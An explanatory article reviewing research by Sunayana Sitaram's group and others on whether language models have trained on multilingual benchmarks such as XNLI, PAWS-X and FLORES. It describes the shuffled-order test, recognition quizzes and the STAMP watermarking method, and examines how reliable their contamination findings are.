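# Sunayana Sitaram on contaminated multilingual benchmarks for language models

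## What contamination is and why multilingual tests are exposed to it

Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, reported signs that seven language models had trained on tests used to measure how well models handle languages other than English. They checked each model against seven popular test sets and found such signs in almost every pairing. If they are right, published scores in Hindi, Swahili or Vietnamese may reflect memory as well as ability.

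A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The seven models were versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and Aya 23, all small and with weights anyone can download. Sunayana Sitaram is a principal researcher at Microsoft Research India who evaluates models across languages and cultures. Her Microsoft Research profile lists Sanchit Ahuja and Varun Gumma among her research fellows.

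A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which lets researchers compare models on equal terms. It is contaminated when its test items appear in the data a model trained on. The 2024 report counts both pre-training, in which a model learns from raw text, and post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and do particular tasks. A benchmark counts as contaminated whether or not the exposure changes the model's score. A model may see a test item once among billions of sentences and retain nothing of it, and its score is then as good a measure as before. Most of the evidence concerns whether a model has seen a test, rather than how much that raised its score.

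### How test items get into training data

An invented item from a Swahili test of everyday reasoning reads, in English, "The baker left the dough beside the warm oven overnight." The model has to choose the more likely result: (a) the dough rose over the rim of the bowl, or (b) the dough froze. The answer key gives (a).

Developers gather most of their pre-training text by crawling the web. Researchers put their tests on the web so that others can run them, often with the answers alongside. A crawler that reaches such a page collects the questions, the options and the answer key together, even if nobody intends it to.

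There is direct evidence that this happens to multilingual tests. In *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024) compiled 566 entries that 23 contributors had submitted to a public database of contamination cases. Some contributors had searched training corpora for strings that match test items. They found development or test items from XNLI, one of the seven benchmarks, in four large corpora that developers often use for pre-training: C4, the Pile, OSCAR and RedPajama-V2. They found items from PAWS-X, another of the seven, in all of these except OSCAR. The report lists a dataset if any of its items were found, so an entry may represent only a handful of items. An entry for a corpus also can't establish that a model saw those items unless the developer has disclosed that the model trained on that corpus.

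Test data can also enter a model more directly, through post-training. Developers need many examples of tasks with good answers to teach a model to follow instructions, and existing research datasets are a cheap source. Sainz and colleagues list FLORES, a translation benchmark and one of the seven, as present in xP3, a collection of research datasets rewritten as prompts for this kind of training.

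Contamination can affect comparisons between models. In *MEGA*, an evaluation that Sitaram led, Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues (2023) tested BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model, against OpenAI's GPT-4. BLOOMZ trailed badly on XNLI (54% accuracy against 75%) and on XCOPA, a test of causal reasoning (60% against 90%), but it led on PAWS-X (82% against 73%) and was slightly ahead on the reading test XQuAD. BLOOMZ's post-training mix included both PAWS-X and XQuAD. For PAWS-X, that need not mean contamination, since the dataset has a portion meant for training and BLOOMZ may simply have learned the task from it. But XQuAD's only public data is the set that evaluators use as the test, and the MEGA team thought it likely that BLOOMZ had trained on it.

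A model trained on the dough item and its answer key can answer (a) by recognising the text, without understanding Swahili or baking. If the item put the dough in the freezer instead of the oven, the right answer would be (b), but a model that recalled the original answer would still choose (a). The benchmark contains only the oven version, so a model that recalls the answer gets the same mark as one that works it out.

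Memorising the same share of a test inflates a model's score much more in a language it handles badly than in one it handles well. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of items it has never seen and has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the test. If the memorised items are neither easier nor harder than the rest, its score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*, which overstates its ability by *m*(1 − *a*). With a fifth of the test memorised, a model whose true ability is 90% scores 92%, and one whose true ability is 40% scores 52%. In practice the share memorised will differ between languages, and English items probably circulate more widely than Swahili ones, which would tend to inflate English scores more.

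### The seven benchmarks and their English sources

The seven tests cover a fair range of what researchers ask of models, and most of them share a way of coming into being.

| Benchmark | Year | Task | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 2018 | Decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | New English items plus professional translations into 14 languages |
| PAWS-X | 2019 | Decide whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same | Professional translation of the English test PAWS into six languages |
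| XQuAD | 2019 | Find the answer to a question in a paragraph | Professional translation of part of the English test SQuAD into ten languages |
| XCOPA | 2020 | Choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event | Translation of the English test COPA into 11 languages, among them Quechua and Haitian Creole |
| XL-Sum | 2021 | Summarise an article | Pairs of articles and summaries in 44 languages |
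| FLORES | 2022 | Translate a passage | The same passages in many languages |
| XStoryCloze | 2022 | Choose the right ending for a four-sentence story | Professional translation of the English test StoryCloze into ten languages |

Five of the seven tests (XNLI, PAWS-X, XQuAD, XCOPA and XStoryCloze) are translations of English tests. FLORES is exposed in its own way because it is a parallel text. The passage in one language is the reference translation for the passage in another, so a web page that includes both contains both the question and the answer.

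Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) built *XNLI* to extend MultiNLI, an English benchmark, to other languages. MultiNLI's test portion was private, so they paid crowd workers to write 7,500 new English items, hired translators, and copied the English answer key unchanged into every other language. They had good reasons to translate, since it kept the items comparable across languages and spared them from training new writers for each one. To check that the meaning survived, they had two bilingual annotators relabel samples. The annotators agreed with the original key on 85% of the English items and 83% of the French ones.

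That result is reassuring about the quality of the test, but it also shows a weakness. If the answers stay the same in translation, anyone who knows the English answer key also knows the Urdu one. A model that has memorised the dough item in English may answer the Swahili version correctly without having seen it, because multilingual models represent sentences with the same meaning in partly similar ways. This is called cross-lingual contamination, in which training on a test in one language raises scores on the same test in another. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) describes an attempt to produce it deliberately by translating the test sets of three English benchmarks and continuing the pre-training of two open multilingual models on the translations.

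The English sources certainly circulate in training data. The database that Sainz and colleagues compiled lists PAWS, the source of PAWS-X, in C4, the Pile and RedPajama-V2. It also links the English StoryCloze to FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model, and a later version of SQuAD to GPT-3. A developer who searched the training data for the Swahili or Thai wording of an item would miss the English version. In the slides for a talk, *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*, Sitaram calls contamination through the English source indirect and lists it separately from direct contamination.

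Several tests can also share one English source. IndicXNLI is a machine translation of XNLI into 11 Indian languages, validated by native speakers. *XNLIeu* (2024) used machine translation to produce a Basque version, which people then corrected. A leak of XNLI's English items therefore affects all three tests. The Basque team also built a small test with no English source, starting from sentences in Basque news stories published after their models' training data was released. This gives much better protection against leaks, but it took far more work per item than translation does.

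Translation is also the usual practice well beyond these seven. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), an audit with Sitaram as last-named author, covers 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. With each language in each dataset counted as one entry, 56% of the entries were translations from English, 36% were original to the language, and 8% were partial adaptations.

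### Why a spoiled test is hard to replace

According to the 2024 report, contamination is a concern because multilingual datasets are "both costly to create and relatively scarce". Researchers can usually replace a contaminated English benchmark with another, but many languages have no alternative.

The 2026 audit reports that 36% of languages appear in only one dataset, although its text also counts 48 such languages out of 219, which would be 22%. Either way, dozens of languages depend on a single test. The median number of task types with a test is 14 for the ten best-resourced languages and typically between one and three for the 160 least-resourced. Of the 51 benchmarks, 22 are at least partly bundles of older datasets, so a user who switches from one suite to another may encounter the same contaminated items again.

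Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that when a language has only one translated dataset, contamination "invalidates the only evidence of model competence". That is too strong as a general rule, because exposure may have raised the score a lot or not at all. But with only one dataset, researchers can't use the usual remedy of checking the suspect score against a second, independent test.

### From dataset cards to statistical tests

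Sitaram's group took up the question because it was worried about its own results. MEGA compared language models on 16 datasets in 70 languages, and the group wanted to know whether the scores reflected ability or memory. The researchers could not inspect GPT-4's training data, so they asked GPT-4 about the tests.

A dataset card is a short standard description of a published dataset. Ahuja and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to fill in each dataset's card with its languages, input and output structure, and a description. They graded the result as full, partial or none. They also noted whether people could view the test data online without downloading it, and whether it was released after September 2021, which they took as the cut-off of GPT-4's training data.

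Of the 15 datasets in the check, GPT-4 fully filled in the cards for eight, including XNLI, PAWS-X and XQuAD, and partially filled in four, including XCOPA, XStoryCloze and XL-Sum. It could not fill in the other three. Based on all three indicators, the team judged most of the datasets highly likely to be in GPT-4's training data. They made an exception for the three datasets whose cards GPT-4 could not fill in, and only weakly suspected XStoryCloze and IndicQA, a question-answering test in Indian languages.

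This evidence is weak, and the team called the investigation preliminary. XNLI's languages and format appear in its own paper and in the many later papers that use it, so a model could complete the card without having seen any test items. The method could also miss contamination, because a crawled copy of the items may not include the benchmark's name, and a model that had memorised them would then fail to complete the card.

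One result in MEGA's table shows how imprecise the check is. GPT-4 completed the card for IndicXNLI, a dataset released in April 2022, seven months after the supposed cut-off. Either some of GPT-4's training data was newer than the team assumed, or GPT-4 inferred the card's contents from the dataset's name and training data about XNLI. In the second case, a completed card is not evidence of exposure.

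GPT-4 and the other models still did far worse in many languages than in English, even though the tests may have leaked, so the team concluded that the real gap might be wider than the one measured. That follows if memorising raised scores in the weaker languages at least as much as in English. If the models had mainly memorised the English items, the real gap would be narrower. Filling in cards could not show which was the case, because it gives a single result for a whole dataset rather than one for each language.

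The follow-up replaced the card with tests on the items themselves. In *MEGAVERSE*, Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to 22 datasets and 83 languages and devoted a section to contamination. They gave two commercial models, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, a recognition quiz in which the model had to pick an item's original wording from among altered copies. Anyone with an open model's weights can compute the probability it assigns to any text, so for open models they used a statistical test of whether the model assigns a higher probability to a dataset's published order than to shuffled orders. The test flagged several datasets. They ran it on only about three small models, all after instruction tuning, so the results did not show at what stage of training the items had entered the training data. The 2024 report repeated the test on newer models, including versions that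 had only been pre-trained.

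## The order test and the 2024 findings

Researchers publish a benchmark as a file with its items in some order. Suppose an item about an umbrella comes right after the one about the dough. The file would be just as good a test with the two swapped. A dataset is exchangeable if every ordering of its items is equally likely. For such a dataset, there is no reason to expect a model to assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one unless the model was trained on the file. In that training, the model learned to predict each stretch of text from what came before it, including the umbrella item from the dough item.

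*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a statistical test that outsiders can run without seeing the training data. The 2024 report relies entirely on this test, under the name "Black Box test".

### How the test works

A model's log probability for a text is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to each word, given the words before it. The simplest version of the order test compares the log probability of the whole dataset in its published order with the log probabilities of *m* shuffled copies. If *k* of the copies score higher than the published order, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1). The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model never saw the dataset.

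This version has two drawbacks. Its p-value can't fall below 1/(*m* + 1), however strongly the model favours the published order, so very small p-values need enormous numbers of shuffles. The published order also has to beat nearly every shuffle, and some shuffles may score well for unrelated reasons, for example because they put duplicate items side by side. Oren and colleagues therefore recommend a version that works in pieces:

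1. Cut the file, in its published order, into blocks of neighbouring items, called shards.
2. Compute the model's log probability for each shard in the published order.
3. Shuffle the items within the shard many times and average the log probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract that average from the published order's log probability, which leaves one difference per shard.
5. Run a one-sided t-test on whether the mean difference across all shards is above zero.

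In an example with invented numbers, a dataset has 48 shards and the differences have a standard deviation of 5. If their mean is 2, the model assigns a shard's published order about seven times the probability of a typical shuffle. The t-statistic is 2 / (5/√48), or about 2.8, and the p-value is about 0.004. The dataset would pass as clean, because the 2024 report required a p-value below 0.0013 to flag contamination. If the mean is 3, t is about 4.2, the p-value is below 0.0001, and the test flags the dataset. A modest preference for the published order, whatever its cause, is enough for the test to flag a dataset if the preference is consistent across shards.

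Oren and colleagues proved that the false alarm rate approaches the chosen threshold if the items are independent draws from one source, so the claim of "proving" in their title depends on that condition.

They also checked that the test detects real exposure by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on Wikipedia text mixed with ten English test sets, each included between one and 100 times. They had shuffled each set beforehand, which makes it exchangeable by construction. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten times or more (p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower) but none of the three that appeared once (p-values between 0.16 and 0.48). In a second experiment with one to seven copies, they put the detection threshold at about four copies.

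The test can miss much heavier exposure than that. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* also reports training two models directly on the original English versions of three benchmarks, and the order test flagged only two of the six resulting models. It missed a Llama 3 8B trained on MMLU, a broad English exam in school and professional subjects, even though that model answered 98% of the questions correctly. The p-value was 0.34. The paper does not give a reason, but a likely one is that training presented the items in a different order from the published file, so the model would know the answers but have no published order to remember.

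### What the 2024 report found

Ahuja and colleagues ran the sharded test on seven models: the base (pre-trained only) and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Gemma 2 9B, plus Aya 23 8B. The abstract mentions "open and closed" models, but all seven have open weights.

For each dataset, they took 5,000 items spread evenly over its languages, split them into 48 shards of about 104 items, and shuffled each shard 768 times. The work took 362 hours on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

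The test flagged 45 of the 49 model-dataset pairs. The four exceptions were Aya 23 on PAWS-X, Aya 23 on XCOPA, and both versions of Llama 3.1 on XL-Sum.

Chance can't explain these results. If no model had seen any of the tests and every dataset were exchangeable, a threshold of 0.0013 would produce about 0.06 false flags in 49 attempts. So either the models trained on the tests in nearly every case, or many of the datasets are not exchangeable in the form the team tested.

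Ahuja and colleagues set the threshold at 1/(1 + 768) and attributed the rule to Oren and colleagues. That number is the lowest p-value the simple version of the test can return with 768 shuffles. The sharded version has no such minimum, and nothing in it ties the threshold to the number of shuffles. With 99 shuffles, the same rule would have given a threshold of 0.01.

This doesn't undermine the 45 flags, because any pair flagged at 0.0013 would also be flagged at the looser, customary 0.05. It could matter for the four exceptions, but the 2024 report gives only crosses and ticks, without p-values. It matters more for the comparison with older models.

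### Are newer models more contaminated?

One of the two conclusions Ahuja and colleagues drew from their table was that newer models are more likely to have benchmarks in their training data. They based this on MEGAVERSE, an earlier paper in which Ahuja and colleagues had run the same test on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. MEGAVERSE used similar settings to the later paper, with 5,000 items per dataset, 700 shuffles and a threshold of 0.001. The table below shows the older p-values beside the newer counts.

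| Dataset | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Newer models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6 of 7 |
| XCOPA | 0.0007 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6 of 7 |
| XQuAD | 0.0164 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 of 7 |
| XNLI | 0.4162 | 0.0374 | 0.1148 | 7 of 7 |
| XStoryCloze | 0.2917 | 0.0274 | 0.2743 | 7 of 7 |
| FLORES | not tested | not tested | not tested | 7 of 7 |
| XL-Sum | not tested | not tested | not tested | 5 of 7 |

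(MEGAVERSE also covered XRiSAWOZ, a set of dialogues translated from Chinese, with p-values of 0.0 for all three models. Its text counts XQuAD as flagged for Gemma too, but 0.0164 is above the threshold.)

The fairest comparison is between the three older models and their instruction-tuned successors on the five datasets both studies covered. The older models have eight of 15 possible flags, and the successors have all 15. The seven additional flags come from XNLI, XStoryCloze and Gemma's result on XQuAD.

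Some of that increase depends on the threshold. At 0.05, the test would also have flagged Gemma 7B on XQuAD and Llama 2 on both XNLI and XStoryCloze, for a total of 11 of the 15 older pairs. The other four, Gemma and Mistral on XNLI and XStoryCloze, would still have gone from unflagged to flagged, because their older p-values range from 0.11 to 0.42. The difference between the generations is therefore real, but smaller than the crosses and ticks suggest.

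It is less clear whether the difference means more contamination. The older models may have been trained on one or two copies of XNLI, too few for the test to detect, and their successors on more. Exposure would then have increased, but the older models would already have been contaminated. Newer models may also be better at using related text nearby, which would make any pattern in a file's order easier to detect. Neither study includes an experiment that separates these explanations.

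### Did the tests enter during pre-training?

The other conclusion was that contamination happens in pre-training and persists through post-training. The evidence is that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 gave the same result on all seven datasets. If the flags reflect exposure, this is good evidence that at least some of the exposure came before instruction tuning, because base models have only been pre-trained.

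Once the base model has been flagged, a second exposure can't change a yes-or-no result, so the test can't rule out further contamination during post-training. It is also poorly suited to finding this contamination if developers shuffle their instruction data and mix it with other tasks. A model could then learn every answer without learning the order, much as the Llama 3 model trained on MMLU apparently did.

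The agreement could also have a less welcome explanation. A model that favours the published order because related items sit next to each other will probably still favour it after instruction tuning, so matching results are to be expected under either explanation.

### Are the datasets exchangeable?

Before testing public models on eight English benchmarks, Oren and colleagues inspected the datasets by hand for numbered items, duplicates and other signs that the order carried information. They then ran the test on a negative control, BioMedLM, which was known not to have seen the benchmarks because its developers had trained it only on medical literature from PubMed. If the control gives the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones, memory of the benchmark can't be the cause.

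MMLU consists of 57 separate files. Oren and colleagues dropped 14 of them because the test flagged one of the control models, BioMedLM or GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. On the files for European and world history, both controls had p-values too small for the software to distinguish from zero. They suspected that the files were not exchangeable but did not identify a cause. A plausible one is that several history questions in a row quote the same document.

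With those precautions, they found little contamination. Outside MMLU, the only low p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on the science benchmark ARC-Easy. They warned against reading much into it because they had run so many tests. The 43 remaining MMLU files gave combined p-values of 0.014 for Llama 2 and 0.011 for Mistral, which they took as a sign of mild contamination.

MEGAVERSE then tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral and found p-values of 0.0 on most of its multilingual datasets. One possible explanation is that multilingual tests leak far more than English ones, which would be surprising because English tests circulate more widely. The other is that the multilingual files have more structure in their order. The 2024 report doesn't describe checking for such structure or running a negative control.

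Three of the seven datasets give particular grounds for concern:

- XQuAD has 1,190 questions on 240 paragraphs, according to *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019), or about five questions per paragraph. If each item includes its paragraph, neighbouring items repeat whole blocks of text.
- For XNLI, Conneau and colleagues had crowd workers write three sentences to go with each starting sentence, or premise. Three items therefore share a premise.
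- FLORES began as 3,001 sentences from 1,175 articles, about three per article, as *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) explains. Its makers divided the data by article, so sentences from one article stayed in the same portion.

In each case, a model that has just processed one item can predict the next more easily if the two are related. Shuffling separates related items and lowers the probability the model assigns to the sequence. Even a model that had never seen the file would then assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one.

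The way the released files were built suggests that they keep related items together. The effect also depends on how Ahuja and colleagues chose their items, which the 2024 report does not explain. Taking the first few hundred items in each language would preserve the groups, but a random sample would break up many of them.

The results partly fit this worry. The test flagged all 21 pairs involving XQuAD, XNLI and FLORES. In the 2026 audit, Uppadhyay and colleagues used a test that measures something else and flagged FLORES in only 1.2% of model-language pairs. But shared passages can't explain why the 2024 test also flagged 24 of the 28 pairs involving PAWS-X, XCOPA, XL-Sum and XStoryCloze, where neighbouring items have no obvious reason to be related.

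The order of the languages could produce a similar effect. If the items were grouped by language, each of XNLI's 15 languages would supply about 333 items, and roughly 14 of the 48 shards would contain a change of language. Such a shard changes language once in the published order but dozens of times when shuffled, so a model will usually assign the shuffled version a lower probability. The 2024 report does not describe how the languages were arranged, so this too is only a possibility.

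The older XNLI results are the best evidence against both worries. XNLI had the same shared premises and the same 15 languages when the group tested Gemma 7B, and the p-value was 0.42. If the file's structure were enough to produce a flag, the test should have flagged the older models too, assuming the team prepared the data the same way both times.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because a file's structure can affect one unexposed model but not another. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) ran the simple version of the order test on models that answer questions about medical images. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the test flagged LLaVA-OneVision with a p-value of 0.002. It also gave a p-value of 0.0016 for BLIP-2, a general model with no documented training on medical questions. Xu and colleagues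 attributed the result to the file's grouping of questions by source slide. Yet InstructBLIP, another general model used as a control, had a p-value of 1.0 on the same file.

A clean result for Gemma 7B therefore does not show that XNLI's order is harmless for Gemma 2. The reply also does not apply to XQuAD or FLORES. Neighbouring items may share the most text in XQuAD, and the test had already flagged Llama 2 and Mistral on it. MEGAVERSE did not test FLORES.

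A control can also strengthen a finding. On OmniMedVQA, another medical test, Xu and colleagues found low p-values for all five audited models and a p-value of 1.0 for the control, BLIP-2. This makes exposure a much better explanation. A similar check should be possible for the multilingual datasets from 2021 and 2022, using a multilingual model whose training data is older than the test. Suitable models would be harder to find for XNLI, which dates from 2018. Without such a check, the 45 flags are strong evidence that the models favour the published order, but weaker evidence that they trained on the tests.

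### What a flag leaves open

The 2024 report gives one yes-or-no result for each model and dataset. It pools the languages, so a flag on XNLI could come from the English items, the Swahili items or all 15 languages together. A user can't tell from the table whether a model's Swahili score is sound.

A flag does not measure how much of a dataset a model was trained on, or how often. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge this and say that measuring the extent of exposure would require access to the training data. They also did not measure whether exposure raised any score. A p-value can't show this, because it depends on how consistently a model assigns a higher probability to the published order, and a model can memorise the order of the questions without answering more of them correctly.

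They offered the results as a "lookup table" for researchers choosing benchmarks. The test flagged each of the seven datasets for at least one model, and even XL-Sum, which had the fewest flags, was flagged for five of the seven models.

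## Recognition quizzes and paraphrase tests

A recognition quiz needs only a model's answers, whereas the order test needs the probability the model assigns to a whole text, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't disclose. Researchers take an item from a benchmark, write several altered copies, and ask the model to pick out the original wording. A model that has memorised the item should do this correctly more often than one that is guessing.

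### How the quiz works

In *Data Contamination Quiz*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) had GPT-4 write the altered copies, or decoys, by replacing some words with synonyms while keeping the meaning and sentence structure. A decoy for the dough item might put the dough "next to" the warm oven. Each question in their quiz (DCQ) offers the original, three decoys and "none of these", and the model answers with a single letter. Such short answers bypass the filters that stop commercial models from reciting copyrighted text.

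Language models tend to favour certain answer positions whatever the options contain, so Golchin and Surdeanu first gave each model a version of the quiz with only decoys. On 100 items from AG News, a set of English news stories, GPT-4 chose option A 29 times, "none of these" 71 times, and B, C and D never. If the original had been at A, GPT-4 would have picked it some of the time because of this position bias alone. They therefore placed it at B, C and D in turn, and GPT-4 picked it 88, 80 and 75 times.

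The best of these results is the upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate corrects for chance with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ). Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which the model picked the original, and *p*ₑ is how often it picked the same position when a decoy was there. For AG News *p*ₑ was zero, so both estimates are 88%.

To check the method, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets too recent to be in either model's earlier training data. The models then recognised 70% to 87% of the items they had trained on, and at most 5% of other items from the same datasets. An older method, in which a model completes an item from its opening words, detected no more than 1% of the trained items. But this was a short round of training dedicated to these items. A model would probably recognise far fewer items that appeared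 only once in its pre-training data, so a low score can't rule out exposure.

### GPT-4 and PaLM 2

In MEGAVERSE, Ahuja and colleagues gave a version of the quiz to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, with 100 items per language from five datasets: PAWS-X, XNLI, XCOPA, TyDiQA (question answering) and UDPOS (identifying each word's part of speech). The model generated three decoys for each item. The team added the original as the fourth option and used a modified kappa to measure chance-adjusted agreement.

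Sitaram and her coauthors judged every dataset except UDPOS highly contaminated, and found higher values for GPT-4 than for PaLM 2. On the English part of XNLI, GPT-4 scored 0.45 and PaLM 2 0.37. If the chance of guessing right were 25%, a score of 0.45 would mean that GPT-4 picked the original about 59 times in 100.

The values varied so much between languages that the ranking is hard to trust. GPT-4 scored 0.45 on XNLI in Urdu but 0.08 in Chinese, where PaLM 2 scored 0.36. On UDPOS, the supposedly cleaner dataset, GPT-4 scored 0.41 in Arabic and only 0.03 in Italian. Ahuja and colleagues suggested that the models had written poor decoys in languages they handled badly. They had also always put the original fourth because of earlier findings about GPT models, and warned that PaLM 2 might favour different positions.

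Because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 each wrote their own decoys, their quizzes differed, and GPT-4's higher scores may partly reflect the decoys it wrote. The study also didn't include a dataset that the models were known not to have seen. The results make exposure to XNLI and PAWS-X more plausible, since GPT-4 could also complete their dataset cards, but the kappa values don't measure how much data leaked.

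### How STAMP compares wordings

A paraphrase test also sets an item beside reworded copies, but it uses the model's probabilities instead of asking the model a question. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, designed one for people who are about to publish a dataset:

1. A language model rewords every item several times, using a different secret key for each version.
2. The owner picks one version at random to publish and keeps the others private.
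3. Later, the owner measures a suspect model's perplexity on all the versions. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so a lower figure means the text is more familiar or more predictable.
4. For each item, the owner subtracts the average perplexity of the private versions from that of the public one. A paired t-test then checks whether the differences are below zero on average.

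The keys control a watermark. At each word, the program uses the key and the preceding text to split the rewording model's vocabulary into two lists, then makes words from one list slightly more likely. This gives each version its own faint pattern of word choices. Because the owner chose the public version at random, a model that wasn't trained on it should not systematically favor it over the other versions.

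To test STAMP, Rastogi and colleagues continued pre-training a one-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mixing in 1,000 items from each of four English benchmarks, once each. STAMP detected all four, with p-values of 0.0007 or lower. Without the watermark, the p-values were roughly 18 to 210 times higher, though still below 0.05. STAMP raised no false alarms on models that had not been trained on the items. The order test, by comparison, needed about four copies of a dataset in its developers' own experiment.

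The guarantee depends on producing the public and private versions in the same way. Rastogi and colleagues state that the method is therefore "inapplicable to already published content", and they criticise earlier tests that compared human-written items with machine rewordings. Language models tend to prefer machine-written text, so a difference may have nothing to do with exposure. A program that only counts words could distinguish originals from rewordings fairly well on most of their datasets, but it could barely distinguish one watermarked version from another.

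### STAMP in the 2026 audit

Uppadhyay and colleagues applied STAMP to datasets that had been public for up to seven years. They had Qwen-3.5 397B, a large multilingual model, reword each item nine times. They then compared each published original with its rewordings, a comparison that STAMP's designers warned against.

The seven models were Aya Expanse 32B and 8B, Tiny Aya Global, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 4B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B. All have downloadable weights and came out between July 2024 and February 2026. None is a leading model of late 2026. The team tested each model on each language of nine datasets and flagged a model-language pair when p was below 0.05. They also ran DCQ on eight of the datasets, with GPT-4.1 writing the decoys.

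| Dataset | Release date in the audit | Pairs flagged by STAMP | Average recognition in DCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | November 2019 | 19 of 28 (67.9%) | 32.6% |
| MMMLU | September 2020 | 2 of 98 (2.0%) | 19.6% |
| FLORES | June 2021 | 15 of 1,252 (1.2%) | not tested |
| MGSM | October 2022 | 35 of 77 (45.5%) | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM | May 2024 | 26 of 124 (21.0%) | 18.4% |
| INCLUDE | November 2024 | 3 of 308 (1.0%) | 18.8% |
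| MILU | November 2024 | 0 of 77 (0.0%) | 21.7% |
| Global MMLU | December 2024 | 5 of 292 (1.7%) | 17.5% |
| IndicParam | November 2025 | 3 of 69 (4.3%) | 14.7% |

(MGSM and AfriMGSM are translations of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. MMMLU and Global MMLU are translations of MMLU. INCLUDE, MILU and IndicParam test knowledge, the last two in Indian languages.)

The test flagged 108 of 2,325 pairs, or 4.6%. A threshold of 0.05 would produce about 116 flags if no model had seen any of the benchmarks, so the total is not evidence of contamination. The concentration of flags in three datasets is. PAWS-X, MGSM and AfriMGSM account for 80 flags from 229 pairs, where chance would produce about 11. The other six datasets have 28 flags, where chance would produce about 105.

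A rate that far below 5% suggests that the test is biased towards clean results on most datasets. A general preference for machine-written text would cause this bias by making the human original look less familiar than it should. The audit's dates allow a rough check. Llama 3.1 8B came out before INCLUDE, MILU and Global MMLU, and the test flagged none of its 97 pairs with them, although a well-calibrated test would have flagged about five. Six of the seven models came out before IndicParam, and the test flagged three of those 57 pairs, almost exactly the expected rate of false alarms. The low figures for newer datasets are therefore weak evidence that they are clean, but there is no sign that the test raises false alarms everywhere.

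It could still do so on particular datasets. PAWS-X and GSM8K both have portions meant for training. A model legitimately trained on those portions would be used to their phrasing, and it might prefer an original test item to a rewording without having seen that item. Each PAWS-X item also consists of two sentences with nearly the same words. If a rewording changes one sentence more than the other, the second becomes harder to predict from the first, and any model will favor the original. The flags on these datasets are reasonable grounds for suspicion, and searches of training corpora have also found PAWS-X items. The audit did not include a set of unpublished PAWS-X or GSM8K items, which would be a useful negative control.

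### Does a dataset's age matter?

Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that a dataset's age and prominence strongly predict contamination. Most of the seven models finished training before the newest datasets appeared or soon afterwards, so their low contamination scores on MILU or IndicParam show mainly that the datasets were new. Tiny Aya Global, released in February 2026, is the best test of whether the datasets leaked later, and STAMP flagged none of its 97 pairs with INCLUDE, MILU and Global MMLU.

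The pattern does not hold among the older datasets. FLORES is older than MGSM and at least as well known, yet its rate is 1.2%, compared with 45.5% for MGSM. MMMLU also appears to be an exception, but the audit seems to have used the date of the English MMLU, which came out before the translations. The age effect comes mostly from PAWS-X and MGSM, which are also both linked to training sets, so the audit cannot separate these influences.

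### What the quiz added

DCQ pointed to the same two datasets. Models picked the original 32.6% of the time on PAWS-X and 30.9% on MGSM, against 14.7% to 21.7% on the other six. Uppadhyay and colleagues compare these rates with the 20% expected by chance, because each question has five options.

The 20% floor is only a rough guide. DCQ deliberately puts the original in positions the model tends to avoid, so a model that recognises nothing can score far below 20%, as Phi-4 did on AfriMGSM with 2.3%. Reporting the best result across positions, however, raises scores. Gemma 3 scored 36.0% on IndicParam, a dataset that appeared eight months after the model. Unless Gemma's training data included the same questions from elsewhere on the web, its score was well above the floor for some reason other than exposure.

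The methods also disagree on individual models. STAMP flagged Tiny Aya Global on PAWS-X in all four languages tested, but that model's recognition rate on the benchmark was 11.4%, the lowest of the seven. Gemma 3 had one of the highest rates, at 41.3%, but STAMP flagged it in only two languages.

Recognition was consistently higher in English:

| Dataset | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
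| PAWS-X | 47.6% | 30.1% |
| AfriMGSM | 45.7% | 15.3% |
| MGSM | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| MILU | 37.9% | 18.6% |
| Global MMLU | 26.1% | 16.6% |

This is what one would expect if English test items circulate more widely. But GPT-4.1 also writes better decoys in English, and that alone could produce a gap. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the decoys differed least from the originals in the Amharic part of AfriMGSM (5.8%) and most in the English part of Global MMLU (48.1%). If GPT-4.1 changed a single word of the dough item in Amharic and half the words in English, a model that had memorised both versions could recognise the English original but would struggle to pick the Amharic one from four nearly identical options. Its Amharic score would fall to the level of guessing, and Amharic would appear uncontaminated even though the model had memorised the item.

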